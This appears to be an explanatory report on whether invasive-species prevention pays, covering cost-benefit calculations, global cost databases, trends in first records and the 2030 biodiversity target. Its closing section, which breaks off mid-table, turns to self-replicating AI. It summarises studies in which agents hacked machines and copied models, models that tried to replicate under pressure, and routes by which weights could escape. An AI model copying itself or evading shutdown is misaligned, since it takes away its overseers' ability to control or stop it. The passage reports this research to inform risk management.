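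Damage to nature is the hardest cost to include. *The Missing Environmental Impacts in Invasive Species Cost Assessments*, by Moran, Wang and colleagues, reviewed the reported costs of invasive species in New South Wales and found that losses to farming and other industries made up 92% of the total, while environmental damage made up less than 1%. Leaving it out can change a decision. In a hypothetical invasion by the Asian green mussel, described by Bland and colleagues, a response costing A$137,500 has a net benefit of A$24.5 million. If environmental damage is not counted, the net benefit falls to about A$660,000, and the response could easily lose out to a project that protects a crop.

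### What other countries could copy

A country with long land borders can use the same rules for cargo from other continents, but its protection also depends on its neighbours' ports. It would do better to agree on common rules with its neighbours, as Canada and the United States eventually did for ships entering the Great Lakes. If a pest is already in a neighbouring country, money would usually be better spent on surveillance near the border and a plan for the first outbreak.

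A poorer country could start with the cheapest parts. It can require the international stamp on wood packaging, use Australia's and New Zealand's published risk analyses, and set up a hotline that accepts photographs. It can also settle in advance who will pay for the response to an outbreak, while no industry knows that it will be the one asking for help. A country that does little now may gain more from each dollar than Australia would, because the first money spent on a layer of protection often achieves the most.

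Registering treatment companies abroad would be harder to copy. It moves much of the cost to exporters and importers, but the government still needs staff to audit the companies. Exporters put up with Australia's rules because they want to sell there, and they might stop supplying a small market with the same rules.

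## Working out whether prevention costs less than control

Officials often justify spending on borders by saying prevention costs less than control. Lodge, Simonin and colleagues (2016), in *Risk analysis and bioeconomics of invasive species*, conclude that prevention has the greatest long-term net benefit of any policy. Whether that holds for a particular measure depends on how often pests would otherwise establish, how much harm they would do, and what the government would do instead.

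### The calculation

A preventive measure avoids some future damage and control costs. Its net benefit in a typical year is

(p₀ − p₁) × L − K − T

Here p₀ is the yearly chance that a pest establishes without the measure, and p₁ is the chance with it. L is the total cost of an establishment, K is the cost of the measure, and T is the value of the trade the measure prevents.

Most of L comes years after the pest arrives, so economists discount it. At a discount rate r, they divide a cost incurred t years from now by (1 + r)^t to get its present value.

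Analysts can easily overstate L. Welsh, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Approaches for estimating benefits and costs of interventions in plant biosecurity*, warn against adding the cost of controlling a pest to the damage it would do uncontrolled, which counts the same harm twice. L should include control costs plus the damage that remains despite control. Adding up costs can also overstate long-term losses, because prices change and businesses adapt. Warziniack, Finnoff and colleagues, in *Stepping stones for biological invasion*, found that models covering only part of the economy greatly overestimated the losses from mussels in the western United States.

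Trade losses can shrink over time. Welsh and colleagues cite a study in which treatment requirements reduced American imports of fruit and vegetables, but the effect faded as exporters gained experience.

In an invented example, a pest has a 20% chance of establishing each year through a busy pathway and a 2% chance through a quiet one. Prevention costs $5 million a year plus $1 million in lost trade, and stops 90% of establishments. Surveillance costs $1 million a year, and each establishment leads to a $10 million eradication attempt that works 60% of the time. If the attempt fails, the pest costs $200 million.

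| Policy | Expected yearly cost, busy pathway | Expected yearly cost, quiet pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the pest is widespread | $40 million | $4 million |
| Prevention | $10 million | $6.4 million |
| Surveillance and eradication | $19 million | $2.8 million |
| Both | $8.8 million | $7.2 million |

Prevention is the best single policy on the busy pathway, and combining it with surveillance is slightly better. On the quiet pathway, prevention costs more than doing nothing, because the government pays $6 million every year to avoid a rare event. Early detection and eradication is cheapest there, since most of its cost arises only when a pest establishes. With these figures, prevention becomes cheaper than early detection and eradication once the yearly chance of establishment exceeds about 7%.

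Early removal is a serious alternative to prevention. Harris and Timmins compared costs across 58 weed control projects in New Zealand and found that removing a plant early cost about 40 times less on average than removing it once it was widespread. Prevention will therefore look better in a study that compares it only with late control than in one that compares it with a good eradication programme.

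### Where the 100-to-1 claim comes from

Many agencies say that prevention returns $100 for every dollar spent. The claim goes back at least to the Victorian Government's *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010), which graphs the area a pest occupies over time. Labels along the curve give the economic return at each stage: 1:100 for prevention, 1:25 for eradication, 1:5–10 for containment, and 1:1–5 for protecting valuable places from a widespread pest.

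The framework gives no calculation or source for these ratios. It cites an estimate that biological control of weeds in Australia has returned about $23 for every dollar spent, but treats this as an exception because biological control usually targets weeds that are already widespread. A later Victorian document, *Eastern region pest animal strategy 2020 2030*, reprints the ratios and labels them "indicative only".

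The claim has also grown as others have repeated it. According to the Invasive Species Centre's *Invasive species and stages of management*, a Canadian page that refers to the Victorian curve, prevention brings returns up to 100 times higher than managing a species after it arrives. On the Victorian figures, prevention returns only four times as much as eradication and 10 to 20 times as much as containment. It returns 100 times as much only when compared with the lowest return on protecting assets.

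Earlier Australian figures were far lower. Parliament of Australia's *Cost of responding to invasive species* (2004) describes a 2002 study which found that weed and pest animal management in Queensland returned up to $3.70 to the public for each dollar spent. That figure covers all kinds of management, so prevention alone would have done better. The study ranked prevention above eradication and eradication above containment, as the Victorian government later did.

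Even the ranking has exceptions. Fleming, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Invasive species and their impacts on agri-ecosystems*, point out that the curve rests on unstated assumptions, including that damage rises in proportion to a pest's numbers. They argue that for some established pests, the best return may come from one large effort to suppress the whole population, followed by cheaper containment.

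The ranking is plausible as a general tendency, but the 100-to-1 ratio appears to be an assumption that nobody has measured.

### What the global totals can show

The InvaCost database contains thousands of published estimates of the costs of invasive species. Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues used it in *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide* (2022) to compare management spending with damage between 1960 and 2020. They included only costs that had actually occurred and came from reliable sources, and converted them to 2017 US dollars.

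| Type of cost | Total |
|---|---|
| Management before invasion, such as border inspection | $2.8 billion |
| Management after invasion, such as eradication and control | $72.7 billion |
| All management, including research and mixed spending | $95.3 billion |
| Damage | $1,130.6 billion |

Governments and others spent about 25 times as much after invasions as before them. This ratio does not measure what the spending achieved, so it cannot show that a dollar of prevention saves $25.

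The $2.8 billion figure is also probably too low. Exporters pay to treat pallets, and importers pay for delays, but the database includes these costs only if someone publishes them.

Cuthbert and colleagues also estimate that delayed management added about $1.2 trillion to the cost of invasions. They found that management began on average 11 years after the first reported damage. They then fitted curves to the yearly global totals and modelled what would have happened if management had started immediately.

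This estimate has two problems as evidence for prevention. The delay it measures begins when a species is already doing damage, so it supports responding faster. The result is also hard to believe, because prompt action would have had to avoid nearly all of the $1,226 billion in recorded damage and management costs, including the damage from species that nobody knows how to control.

Critics including Boltovskoy, Sagoff and Sax object that the InvaCost database records costs without the benefits some alien species bring. They also suspect that harmless species, incidental costs and failed eradication programmes may make up much of the total. *Recent advances in availability and synthesis of the economic costs*, a 2023 review by researchers involved in InvaCost, acknowledges such criticism but responds that the totals are still conservative because so many costs are missing, especially from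 poorer and non-English-speaking countries. Both sides may be right, since a database can contain doubtful entries and still leave out much of the harm. Either way, the totals are weak evidence about the return on any policy.

*Damage costs from invasive species exceed management expenditure* (Bradshaw, Hulme and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to compare 56 countries. Countries that traded more had less damage relative to their management spending. Their spending may have reduced the damage, but they may also keep better records of what they spend.

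### Filling the gaps in InvaCost

Soto, Courtois and colleagues (2025), in *Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap in costs*, tried to estimate some of the missing costs. They took 162 species with reliable national cost figures and identified countries where those species live but nobody has reported a cost. They predicted the cost in each country from its amount of suitable habitat, the size of its economy, its population and its farmland.

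This raised the total for 1960–2022 from $127 billion to $784 billion, an increase of 518%, but the estimates range from $228 billion to $5,025 billion. The better of the two damage models explained about half of the variation in reported damage, and the better model for management spending explained about a quarter.

The published *Peer Review File* shows how much the results depended on modelling choices. One reviewer of the first draft objected that the cost model was poorly validated and that the estimates looked far more precise than they were. The team added a second model and gave ranges for the estimates, but the next draft put costs above the national income of six countries and at 63% of Britain's. The same reviewer called these figures implausibly large and calculated that the draft's global total came to $2.9 trillion a year, or 3.2% of the world economy.

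The study originally gave a total of about $2.2 trillion for the whole period when it was published in May 2025. In October, the journal issued an *Author Correction* (2025) that reduced the total to $784 billion, about a third of the original figure. Some of the text no longer matches. It still includes the "17-fold" gap and the statement that costs are 518 times higher than recorded, although $784 billion is about six times the recorded $127 billion. It also gives the costs as over 3% of the world economy, but the corrected average of $12.45 billion a year is closer to 0.01%.

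The corrected study supports the conclusion that InvaCost misses much of the cost of invasions, particularly in Asia and Africa. It does not estimate how much prevention would reduce that cost.

### Studies of particular policies

Studies of single pathways are more useful because they compare a policy with an alternative. In *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure*, Leung, Lodge and colleagues (2002) asked how much it would be worth paying to keep zebra mussels, which clog cooling pipes, out of a lake with a power plant. They used stochastic dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a period to find the best decision at each step when the future is uncertain.

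The team estimated the risk from 95 Michigan lakes, 56% of which were still free of mussels after seven years. That implies a 0.7% chance of invasion each month. Treating the pipes cost $1.6 million each time, and the best policy after an invasion was to treat them once a year. The team concluded that society should be willing to pay up to $27,000 a month, or $324,000 a year, to reduce the chance of invasion by a tenth.

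The figure can be checked with the formula above. A tenth of 0.7% is 0.07%, and dividing $27,000 by 0.07% gives about $39 million, the amount an invasion would have to cost. Pipe treatments at $1.6 million a year would cost about that much over 24 years.

The study compared the $324,000 with the $825,000 that the US Fish and Wildlife Service spent in 2001 on all aquatic invaders in all the country's lakes. The contrast is striking, but few lakes have a power plant. The team also had no data on the cost of reducing the risk by a tenth, so they calculated the most that prevention could be worth, not its actual return. But they counted only damage to industry, not the mussels' effects on the lake itself.

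*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventative Management for Zebra and Quagga Mussels* (Thomas, 2010) found less favourable results for a real programme against the same kind of mussel. It modelled Colorado's compulsory boat inspections on a connected system of reservoirs. The inspections made an invasion less likely, but they could cost more than they saved on controlling mussels in pipes and dams. Like the Michigan study, this one left out ecological damage, so inspections might still be worthwhile. Together, the two studies suggest that boat inspection pays for itself on only some lakes.

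Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007), in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, compared Australia's screening of imported plants with letting every plant in. They counted lost sales of harmless plants that screening refuses as a cost, and considered periods from 10 to 500 years. Screening produced a net benefit, even with assumptions chosen to count against it.

Whether screening is cost-effective depends on the base rate, which is the share of screened plants that would become weeds. O'Donnell, in *More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study*, reports that the study assumed a rate of 5.4%. At the questionnaire's average error rates, screening would then refuse about six harmless plants for each weed it stopped. At a base rate of 0.5%, it would refuse 66, and a weed would have to do 11 times as much damage for screening to break even. The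 study's result is therefore convincing under its assumptions for Australia, but less secure for a country where few ornamentals escape.

Screening imported animals may also save more than it costs. A 2011 study of reptiles and amphibians imported to the United States estimated net benefits of about $54,000 to $141,000 per species, according to UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows*. The estimate is for a proposed national screening system and assumes that species that become established do a moderate amount of harm.

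Brian Leung led a 2014 study of ISPM 15, the international standard for treating wood packaging. Welsh and colleagues report that the study found a cumulative net benefit to the United States of more than $11 billion by 2050. They also cite a cost of $1.40 per pallet and a fall of about 50% in infested arrivals, but the longer record now shows a 36% fall in the infestation rate. If the damage avoided is proportional to the fall, the benefits would be 28% smaller than at 50%. Treatment would cost the same, so the net benefit would shrink by more than 28%. The standard would be worth more than this if treatment also leaves fewer insects in the shipments that are still infested.

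The broadest estimate covers Australia's whole biosecurity system. In 2020 Aaron Dodd and colleagues simulated the spread of many groups of pests and diseases across the country over 50 years, with and without the system. They valued its benefits, including avoided damage to nature as well as farming, at about A$314 billion, with an average return of about 30 to 1.

That return is well below 100 to 1, and it covers surveillance and eradication as well as prevention. It is also an average measured against having no system, so an Australian minister could not expect an extra dollar of spending to return $30.

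### Discount rates and rare disasters

Soto and colleagues found that damage peaks about 46 years after a species is introduced. Prevention is paid for now, so the discount rate can determine whether it looks worthwhile. Damage of $100 million 46 years from now is equivalent to about $26 million today at a rate of 3%, but only about $4 million at 7%.

In the busy pathway example, suppose the $200 million cost of an establishment is the present value, at a 3% discount rate, of $779 million in damage 46 years later. At 7%, the same damage would have a present value of only $35 million. Prevention would then cost $6.7 million a year, slightly less than the $6.9 million expected cost of doing nothing, and early detection would be cheapest at $5.8 million. Because the discount rate alone can change the results this much, an analyst should show them at several rates, especially for trees and wildlife,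 where much of the harm falls on later generations.

Rare disasters, however, can lead analysts to underestimate the average cost of an invasion. Suppose that 99 of every 100 invasions cost $1 million and the other costs $10 billion. The average is about $101 million, but an analyst who studied 20 past invasions would have an 82% chance of seeing no disaster and so estimating the average at $1 million. Recorded costs are also uneven, with damage in 2004 alone making up 19% of the six-decade total that Cuthbert and colleagues counted.

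An average based on a few ordinary pests will therefore usually understate the value of prevention, but if the sample happens to include a disastrous one, the average may greatly overstate it. This uncertainty is another reason to manage whole pathways instead of single species.

The evidence that prevention costs less than living with established pests is strongest for cheap measures on busy pathways, such as treating wood packaging, and for screening plants when refusing one costs little. In these cases, prevention is probably the less expensive option. The evidence that prevention costs less than early eradication is much weaker, because the main policy studies do not compare the two. Prevention can cost more than it saves when pests rarely establish through a pathway or when an expensive inspection programme protects little.

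### Why governments may still spend too little

Even where prevention pays, a government may have reason to neglect it, because elections come sooner than invasions do. For a hypothetical lake in their study, Leung and colleagues found that a manager planning 25 years ahead should invest in prevention, while one planning five years ahead should spend nothing on it, because most of the damage would come later.

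Caution can have the same effect. Finnoff, Shogren and colleagues (2007), in *Take a risk*, simulated managers with different attitudes to risk, at discount rates from 0% to 15%. The most cautious managers spent less than the others on keeping mussels out and more on controlling them. Killing mussels that are already present brings a fairly certain benefit, whereas money spent on prevention may be wasted, either because the mussels come anyway or because they would never have come. At a 3% discount rate, the most cautious managers faced an average yearly chance of invasion 115% higher than managers who were indifferent to risk.

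Successful prevention is also hard to see. A minister can visit a farm where officials have eradicated a pest, but nobody sees the beetles killed by heat treatment in a kiln abroad.

Ahmed (2021) notes that the people who pay for prevention are often not the ones who benefit, so those holding the budget demand strong justification for spending early. Importers pay for treatment, while the savings go to farmers, park managers and homeowners who may never learn of them. Each farmer also has an incentive to let others pay, because keeping a pest out protects everyone, including those who didn't contribute. The Victorian Government suggests levies as one way for an industry to overcome this problem.

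Warziniack and colleagues describe preventing the spread of mussels as a "weak-link" public good, meaning that everyone's protection depends on whoever does least. A state that inspects every boat at its lakes gains less if mussels are spreading through a neighbouring state's lakes, and the neighbour has little reason to consider that loss when setting its own budget.

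## Judging whether prevention has slowed new arrivals

Prevention may not be keeping up with trade, even where it costs less than control. Researchers usually judge this from first records, the earliest documented sightings of an alien species in each country or region. The number of new records has risen for two centuries. But these records are a poor measure of policy's effect, because a species found this year may have arrived decades ago.

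### What the first records show

In *No saturation in the accumulation of alien species worldwide* (2017), Seebens, Blackburn and colleagues compiled 45,813 first records of 16,926 established alien species in 282 countries, islands and other regions. New records averaged fewer than eight a year between 1500 and 1800, then climbed to a maximum of 585 in 1996, slowing only during the two world wars. Of all the records, 37% date from 1970 to 2014.

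The team expected fewer new records of mammals, birds and plants in recent decades, because people often introduce these on purpose, which governments can regulate. They expected accidental arrivals to rise with trade.

| Group | Trend in new records up to 2000 |
|---|---|
| Mammals | Rose until about 1950, then fell |
| Fishes | Rose until about 1950, then fell, except in Europe |
| Plants | Rose steeply in the 19th century and stayed high |
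| Birds and reptiles | Rose, mostly after 1950 |
| Insects, molluscs, crustaceans and algae | Rose steeply after 1950 |

The expectation about deliberate introductions held for mammals but not for plants or birds.

The trends stop at 2000 because many later discoveries had not yet reached the databases. The team's conclusion that past efforts were not effective enough therefore applies to 20th-century rules. The wood packaging standard, the Ballast Water Management Convention and the EU's list of banned species all came later.

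*Biological invasions*, a 2025 review by Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues, lists 37,591 established alien species. The team combined seven databases, so the increase in the total since 2017 does not measure new arrivals. They found that the number of new records was still rising in every group except mammals, and in nearly all regions. Richardson, Bacher and colleagues reported in *Biological Invasions* in 2026 that numbers in most groups are growing faster than ever. The two reviews are not independent, because they share several authors, and the 2025 review updates a chapter of the 2023 IPBES assessment.

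IPBES expects the number of alien species to grow by more than a third by 2050 under "business as usual", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. The 2025 review puts the increase at 36%, averaged across eight continental regions and seven groups of organisms. Because the projection assumes that past trends continue, it can't show what stricter rules would achieve.

### Why discoveries can rise while arrivals stay constant

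In 2003 Christopher Costello and Andrew Solow pointed out that the number of introduced species discovered each year can keep rising even if the number arriving each year stays the same, because undiscovered species accumulate and there are more to find.

Suppose ten alien species establish in a country every year, and people have a 5% chance of finding each undiscovered one in any year. After year 50, a new rule halves the number of arrivals.

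| Year | New species establishing | Species discovered | Still undiscovered at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.0 | 76 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.4 | 122 |
| 50 | 10 | 9.2 | 175 |
| 60 (tenth year of the rule) | 5 | 7.5 | 143 |

Discoveries rise about eighteenfold in the first 50 years, although arrivals are constant. The rule then halves arrivals at once, but ten years later discoveries have fallen by only 18%. If search effort had also doubled in year 51, people would have found 18 species that year, and the rule would have appeared to fail badly.

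In *Invasion trends*, McGeoch, Buba and colleagues simulated a constant rate of introductions with various patterns of searching, and found that the searching alone could produce strongly rising trends.

The average delay in the example is about 20 years, and some real delays are much longer. Biologists first caught the spiny water flea, a small predatory crustacean, in Lake Ontario in 1982, and most blamed ballast water. *Rewriting the history of the invasive spiny water flea in North America* (Kontou, Ascough and colleagues, 2026) reports finding its tail spines in Ontario lake mud from the late 19th century. Radiocarbon dating of the oldest spines tested shows only that they formed before the mid-1950s, so the earlier dates depend on the age of the surrounding mud. Either way, the animal was there for decades before anyone noticed. A lake may need to hold several million of them before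 a sampling net catches one. The species may also have reached North America without human help.

*Historical ecology of a biological invasion* describes a clam that reached the northern Adriatic about 25 years before anyone detected it, and another bivalve that went unnoticed in Britain for 150 years. Researchers tend to report delays like these because they are surprising, so the typical delay is probably shorter.

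A species first recorded in a country may also have spread from a neighbour rather than arrived through the country's own imports. Seebens and colleagues checked for this in 2017 by counting only each species' first record on each continent, and found similar but less clear trends.

Delayed discovery probably can't explain the whole global rise. If arrivals are steady and the chance of discovery is fixed, the number found each year levels off, at ten in the example. The number actually found each year grew about 76-fold between the average for 1500–1800 and the maximum in 1996. Discoveries can keep rising longer if people search more or if growing populations become easier to find. But trade also expanded greatly over that time, so arrivals probably grew too.

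McGeoch and colleagues tried to separate the two effects for invasive plants, using Solow and Costello's 2004 model. They estimated more introductions in 1960 than the records suggest, and fewer in 2000, so the real increase was smaller than it looked. The estimated rate was accelerating in some countries and stable or falling in others.

### Three explanations for the rise

Even if arrivals are rising, prevention may still be doing some good. The explanations below make different predictions.

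| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Prevention fails | Arrivals rise with trade, whether or not governments regulate the route |
| Prevention works, but trade grows faster | Each shipment brings fewer species, but the total still rises |
| Prevention works only where governments apply it strictly | Arrivals fall on strictly controlled routes and keep rising elsewhere |

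The best evidence that growth in trade is offsetting prevention comes from inspections of wood packaging, where rising container traffic roughly cancelled out a lower infestation rate. First records offer weaker evidence. In the 2017 study, new records of insects, molluscs and algae rose with the value of imports, but each extra dollar of trade added fewer species when imports were already high. This could mean that trade had become cleaner, or that many of the species able to make the journey had already arrived. The study did not find this slowdown for plants or crustaceans.

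A change in fashion can slow new arrivals and be mistaken for the effect of a law. Mammals are easy to see and people mostly moved them on purpose, so regulation is a plausible reason for their slowdown. Stricter rules on farming animals probably did reduce escapes, but people had also lost interest in releasing foreign game, and the societies that once released it had lost public support. *Alien Plants Introduced by Different Pathways Differ in Invasion Success* finds a similar pattern among Czech plants. The growth in deliberately released species slowed at the beginning of the 20th century, while arrivals of stowaways had been accelerating since 1850.

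New Zealand is the 2017 study's main example of a strict law that worked. Seebens and colleagues attribute a drop in first records of plants there in the 1990s to the Biosecurity Act 1993 and a permitted list. The timing makes this doubtful. New Zealand's approval rule for new organisms covers species that were absent in July 1998, near the end of the decade. Garden plants can also take decades to establish in the wild, so a ban on importing new ones should affect first records much later. The drop may have had another cause, such as people searching less for new plants.

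In the United States, fewer new insect species of certain feeding types arrived after the Plant Quarantine Act of 1912. Imports of live plants grew faster later in the century, but arrivals of new sap-sucking pests did not rise to match. Effective rules would produce this pattern, although here too there may have been few new species left to arrive.

Comparing shipping routes gives the clearest support for strict rules. Discoveries of new non-native species in the Great Lakes fell by 85% after officials began inspecting every ocean-going ship. In the North Sea, where no comparable inspections applied, discoveries rose from 2.9 new species a year in 1950–1999 to 4.3 in 2000–2014 and 7 in 2015–2022. More searching may explain part of that rise. Seawater also kills many freshwater stowaways, which helps protect the Great Lakes but not the North Sea.

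About three-quarters of the Mediterranean's alien animals came through the Suez Canal, which remains open to marine life. Off Israel, the number of alien animal species rose from 138 in 1970 to 432 in 2020. *Spatio‐temporal dynamics of exotic fish species in the Mediterranean Sea* reports that the running total of alien fish closely tracked the running total of sightings. That alone is weak evidence that searching drove the increase, because two totals that can never fall will almost always rise together.

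A strict rule can also leave part of a pathway open. The EU banned imports of wild-caught birds after a bird flu outbreak in 2005, which greatly reduced the trade with other continents. But Europeans still trade captive-bred birds among themselves, and some of these could escape.

Complete failure of prevention fits the evidence least well, mainly because of the Great Lakes. The other two explanations can both be true, since a strict rule on one route has little effect on the worldwide total while trade grows on all the others. Canavan and colleagues add that established populations are increasingly a source of further invasions.

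### The target for 2030

In December 2022, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which sets 23 targets for 2030. CBD's *The Role of Target 6 in Implementing the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* summarises the target on invasive species. Under this target, countries should manage pathways, keep out "priority" invasive species, and cut the introduction and establishment of other known or potential invasive species by at least 50%. They should also eradicate or control invasive species, especially in places such as islands.

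The convention's guidance, *Invasive Alien Species*, lets each country choose its priority species. The 50% cut applies to the other species. To measure it, a country has to know how many were arriving before. The framework's default reference period is 2011–2020, where data exist. But some species discovered in those years had arrived much earlier, and some that arrived in those years are still undiscovered.

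Governments are supposed to report the rate at which invasive species establish. The convention's indicator page, *Invasive Alien Species*, defines this as the number "expected to have established" per year or other period, so it is an estimate rather than a count of sightings. According to *b3alien*, a paper on software for the calculation, the indicator builds on Solow and Costello's method. Their model assumes that the number of discoveries depends on how many species arrive and how likely people are to find them, then estimates the trend in arrivals that best fits the records.

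The model needs no data on searching, so most countries could use it. But it assumes that introductions grow or shrink at a steady percentage rate and that searching changes in only one direction. McGeoch and colleagues warn that either assumption can fail. A rule that suddenly halves arrivals violates the first, and a budget cut after years of expanding surveys violates the second. *Evaluating models for estimating introduction rates of alien species from discovery records*, by Buba, Kiflawi and colleagues, compares this model with alternatives, including new ones that use separate data on searching.

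The deadline is also too close for raw discovery counts to be much use. If the country in the earlier example had halved arrivals at the start of 2023, its discoveries would be only about 15% lower by 2030, so it would appear to have missed the target badly even though it had met it.

Not all countries have adopted the same goal. *Target 06*, an unofficial compilation of national commitments, reports that most countries that explicitly address the target have adopted the 50% cut, while Yemen aims for no new introductions. Spain and the EU want to halve the number of Red List species threatened by invasive species. A government could make progress towards that goal by removing rats from islands, even if it prevented no new arrivals.

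CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that the world is off track to meet the framework's 23 targets. In August 2026 the convention's executive secretary said that fewer than half of the national targets that countries had assessed were on track, according to Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026). Carbon Brief's *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030* (2026) reports that only 66% of countries had produced their new national report.

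These figures mostly describe plans and actions. In key messages for the global review, the CBD said it was too early to detect any change in biodiversity outcomes. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether introductions worldwide have fallen since 2022.

### What data would show that a rule worked

Officials could get the most direct evidence by inspecting randomly chosen shipments or ballast tanks, using the same method for several years before a rule takes effect and after it does. Inspecting a similar route without the rule would show what would have happened anyway. Governments could create such a comparison by introducing a rule at some ports a few years earlier than at others.

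To learn whether fewer species are establishing, a country also needs to record how hard people search for them. McGeoch and colleagues suggest measures such as the area surveyed, the number of inspections at high-risk sites and the time spent searching, but they found no comparable national data on survey effort. Effort is easier to track with fixed traps and regular DNA samples from water, because it stays the same from year to year.

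Until such data exist, records of native species can provide a rough check. If records of native beetles double while those of alien beetles rise by only 50%, people are probably searching more, and alien beetles may make up a smaller share of the beetles they find. This comparison works only if people look for both kinds in the same places, and a campaign to find one notorious pest would distort it.

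Small countries also discover too few new invasive species to judge reliably whether they have met the target. A country that normally discovers one a year would expect eight in eight years. If the true rate had not changed, it would still have about a 10% chance of finding four or fewer and appearing to meet the target. If the true rate had halved, it would have a 37% chance of finding more than four and appearing to miss it. Neighbouring countries could reduce both errors by pooling their records, provided they count only once any species that spreads between them.

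## Applying pathway management to self-replicating AI

Some researchers compare self-replicating AI to an invasive species, because copies that spread by themselves could be as hard to remove as the pythons in the Everglades. In autonomous replication, an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps itself running without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts only complete, working replicas. These need the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the software that runs them. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, so preventing a release largely means controlling where the weights go.

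### What the evidence shows

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with defining "rogue replication" as a separate threat in 2024. METR described AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) divided the ability to self-replicate into four parts: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to those computers for long periods.

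AISI's *RepliBench* tested seven leading models of the time on 20 kinds of task. On 15 of them, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. No model fooled a simple identity check, although AISI expected later models to do much better. It tested each part of replication separately, so a good score did not mean that a model could replicate from start to finish.

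Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence in 2026. They instructed AI agents to break into a computer and set up a working copy of a model there. In one run, an agent started a chain of three copies on computers in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The newest Anthropic model succeeded in most attempts, whereas one released nine months earlier rarely did. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered this rapid improvement the most important finding.

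The targets were easy because each had a planted flaw and no defences. The agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights).

The largest models need a data centre, where somebody can switch them off. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated whether smaller models could run without one. They split an open-weight model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. It ran, but produced fewer than 20 words a minute. In a separate test, they used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese open-weight model, spread a small model to all eight in four of five trials. Small models completed many of the steps but not the whole sequence.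 Zhou and Freeman expect them to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs a software company, objected that the researchers had launched the agents, told them to spread and left the target machines without passwords (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). The model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). These are fair objections. Air and colleagues also launched their agents and told them to spread, but those agents had to break into the target machines. The ones running on open-weight models left self-contained copies of themselves, though those copies ran on powerful data-centre chips. Neither experiment produced a copy that could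 both break in and sustain itself on household devices.

Even a large infestation of such devices would have limited computing power. Two million of them could run about 133,000 copies but would together match only about 40 H100s, a common data-centre chip, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese news report *Claude团队又搞事* (2026).

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed had conflicting findings. Their review covered systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about current models.

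It is less clear whether a model would replicate without instructions. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate under work pressure when they had access to a computing cluster. Wiblin suggests models might do this because developers train them to solve hard problems by whatever means they can find, and extra computing power helps. Vermes reports in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* that METR expects unauthorised deployments of AI agents to become substantially more robust. But a release does not depend on the model's motives, because a person can tell it to spread.

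### Proposals that borrow from biology

In *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone propose using the laws and eradication programmes that protect the Everglades from invasive pets as a guide to regulating abandoned AI-controlled objects, such as delivery robots.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more concerned about AI systems that evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the open environment selects them. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want AI reproduction to stay under complete, central human control. Partial control could favour the copies best at escaping it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria (TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*).

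The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close this danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they respond that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want a measurable way to decide which systems need controls. Regulators would need one because they could hardly approve every copy of every program.

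Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the ecology of small populations. In their model, a population of N cooperating agents grows if

κ × p(N) > μ

Here p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt to add agents succeeds, and κ is the number of agents a success adds per existing agent. μ is the share of agents lost over the same period, for instance because somebody detects and shuts them down. If larger groups succeed more often, there can be a critical size below which the population dies out and above which it grows. This is a strong form of the Allee effect seen in animals that struggle to find mates.

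Suppose each success adds one agent for every two existing ones (κ = 0.5), and defenders remove 10% of agents in each period. The population then grows only if attempts succeed more than 20% of the time. Ten agents with a 5% success rate would die out, but 1,000 agents with a 40% success rate would grow by an average of 10% per period. If defenders removed 25% instead, even the larger group would shrink. As with pests, surveillance and response can therefore prevent establishment even after a release.

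Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory. It assumes that the share of agents lost stays constant, although a large population might be easier to detect. They recommend "population pacing", in which developers test gradually larger groups of agents in controlled environments, because 10,000 agents may be unsafe even if ten are safe.

Nobody seems to have proposed a full pathway scheme for AI. The routes, measures and lessons that follow are inferences from the biological cases.

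### Five ways that weights could get out

| Route | Point of control | Who holds it | Main rules or commitments in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights | The decision to publish | Developer | EU code of practice, draft Chinese export controls |
| Someone steals them | Storage and staff access | Developer and its cloud provider | EU code, California law, company security policies |
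| Someone exposes them by accident | Access settings and sharing with partners | Developer and its partners | The same as for theft |
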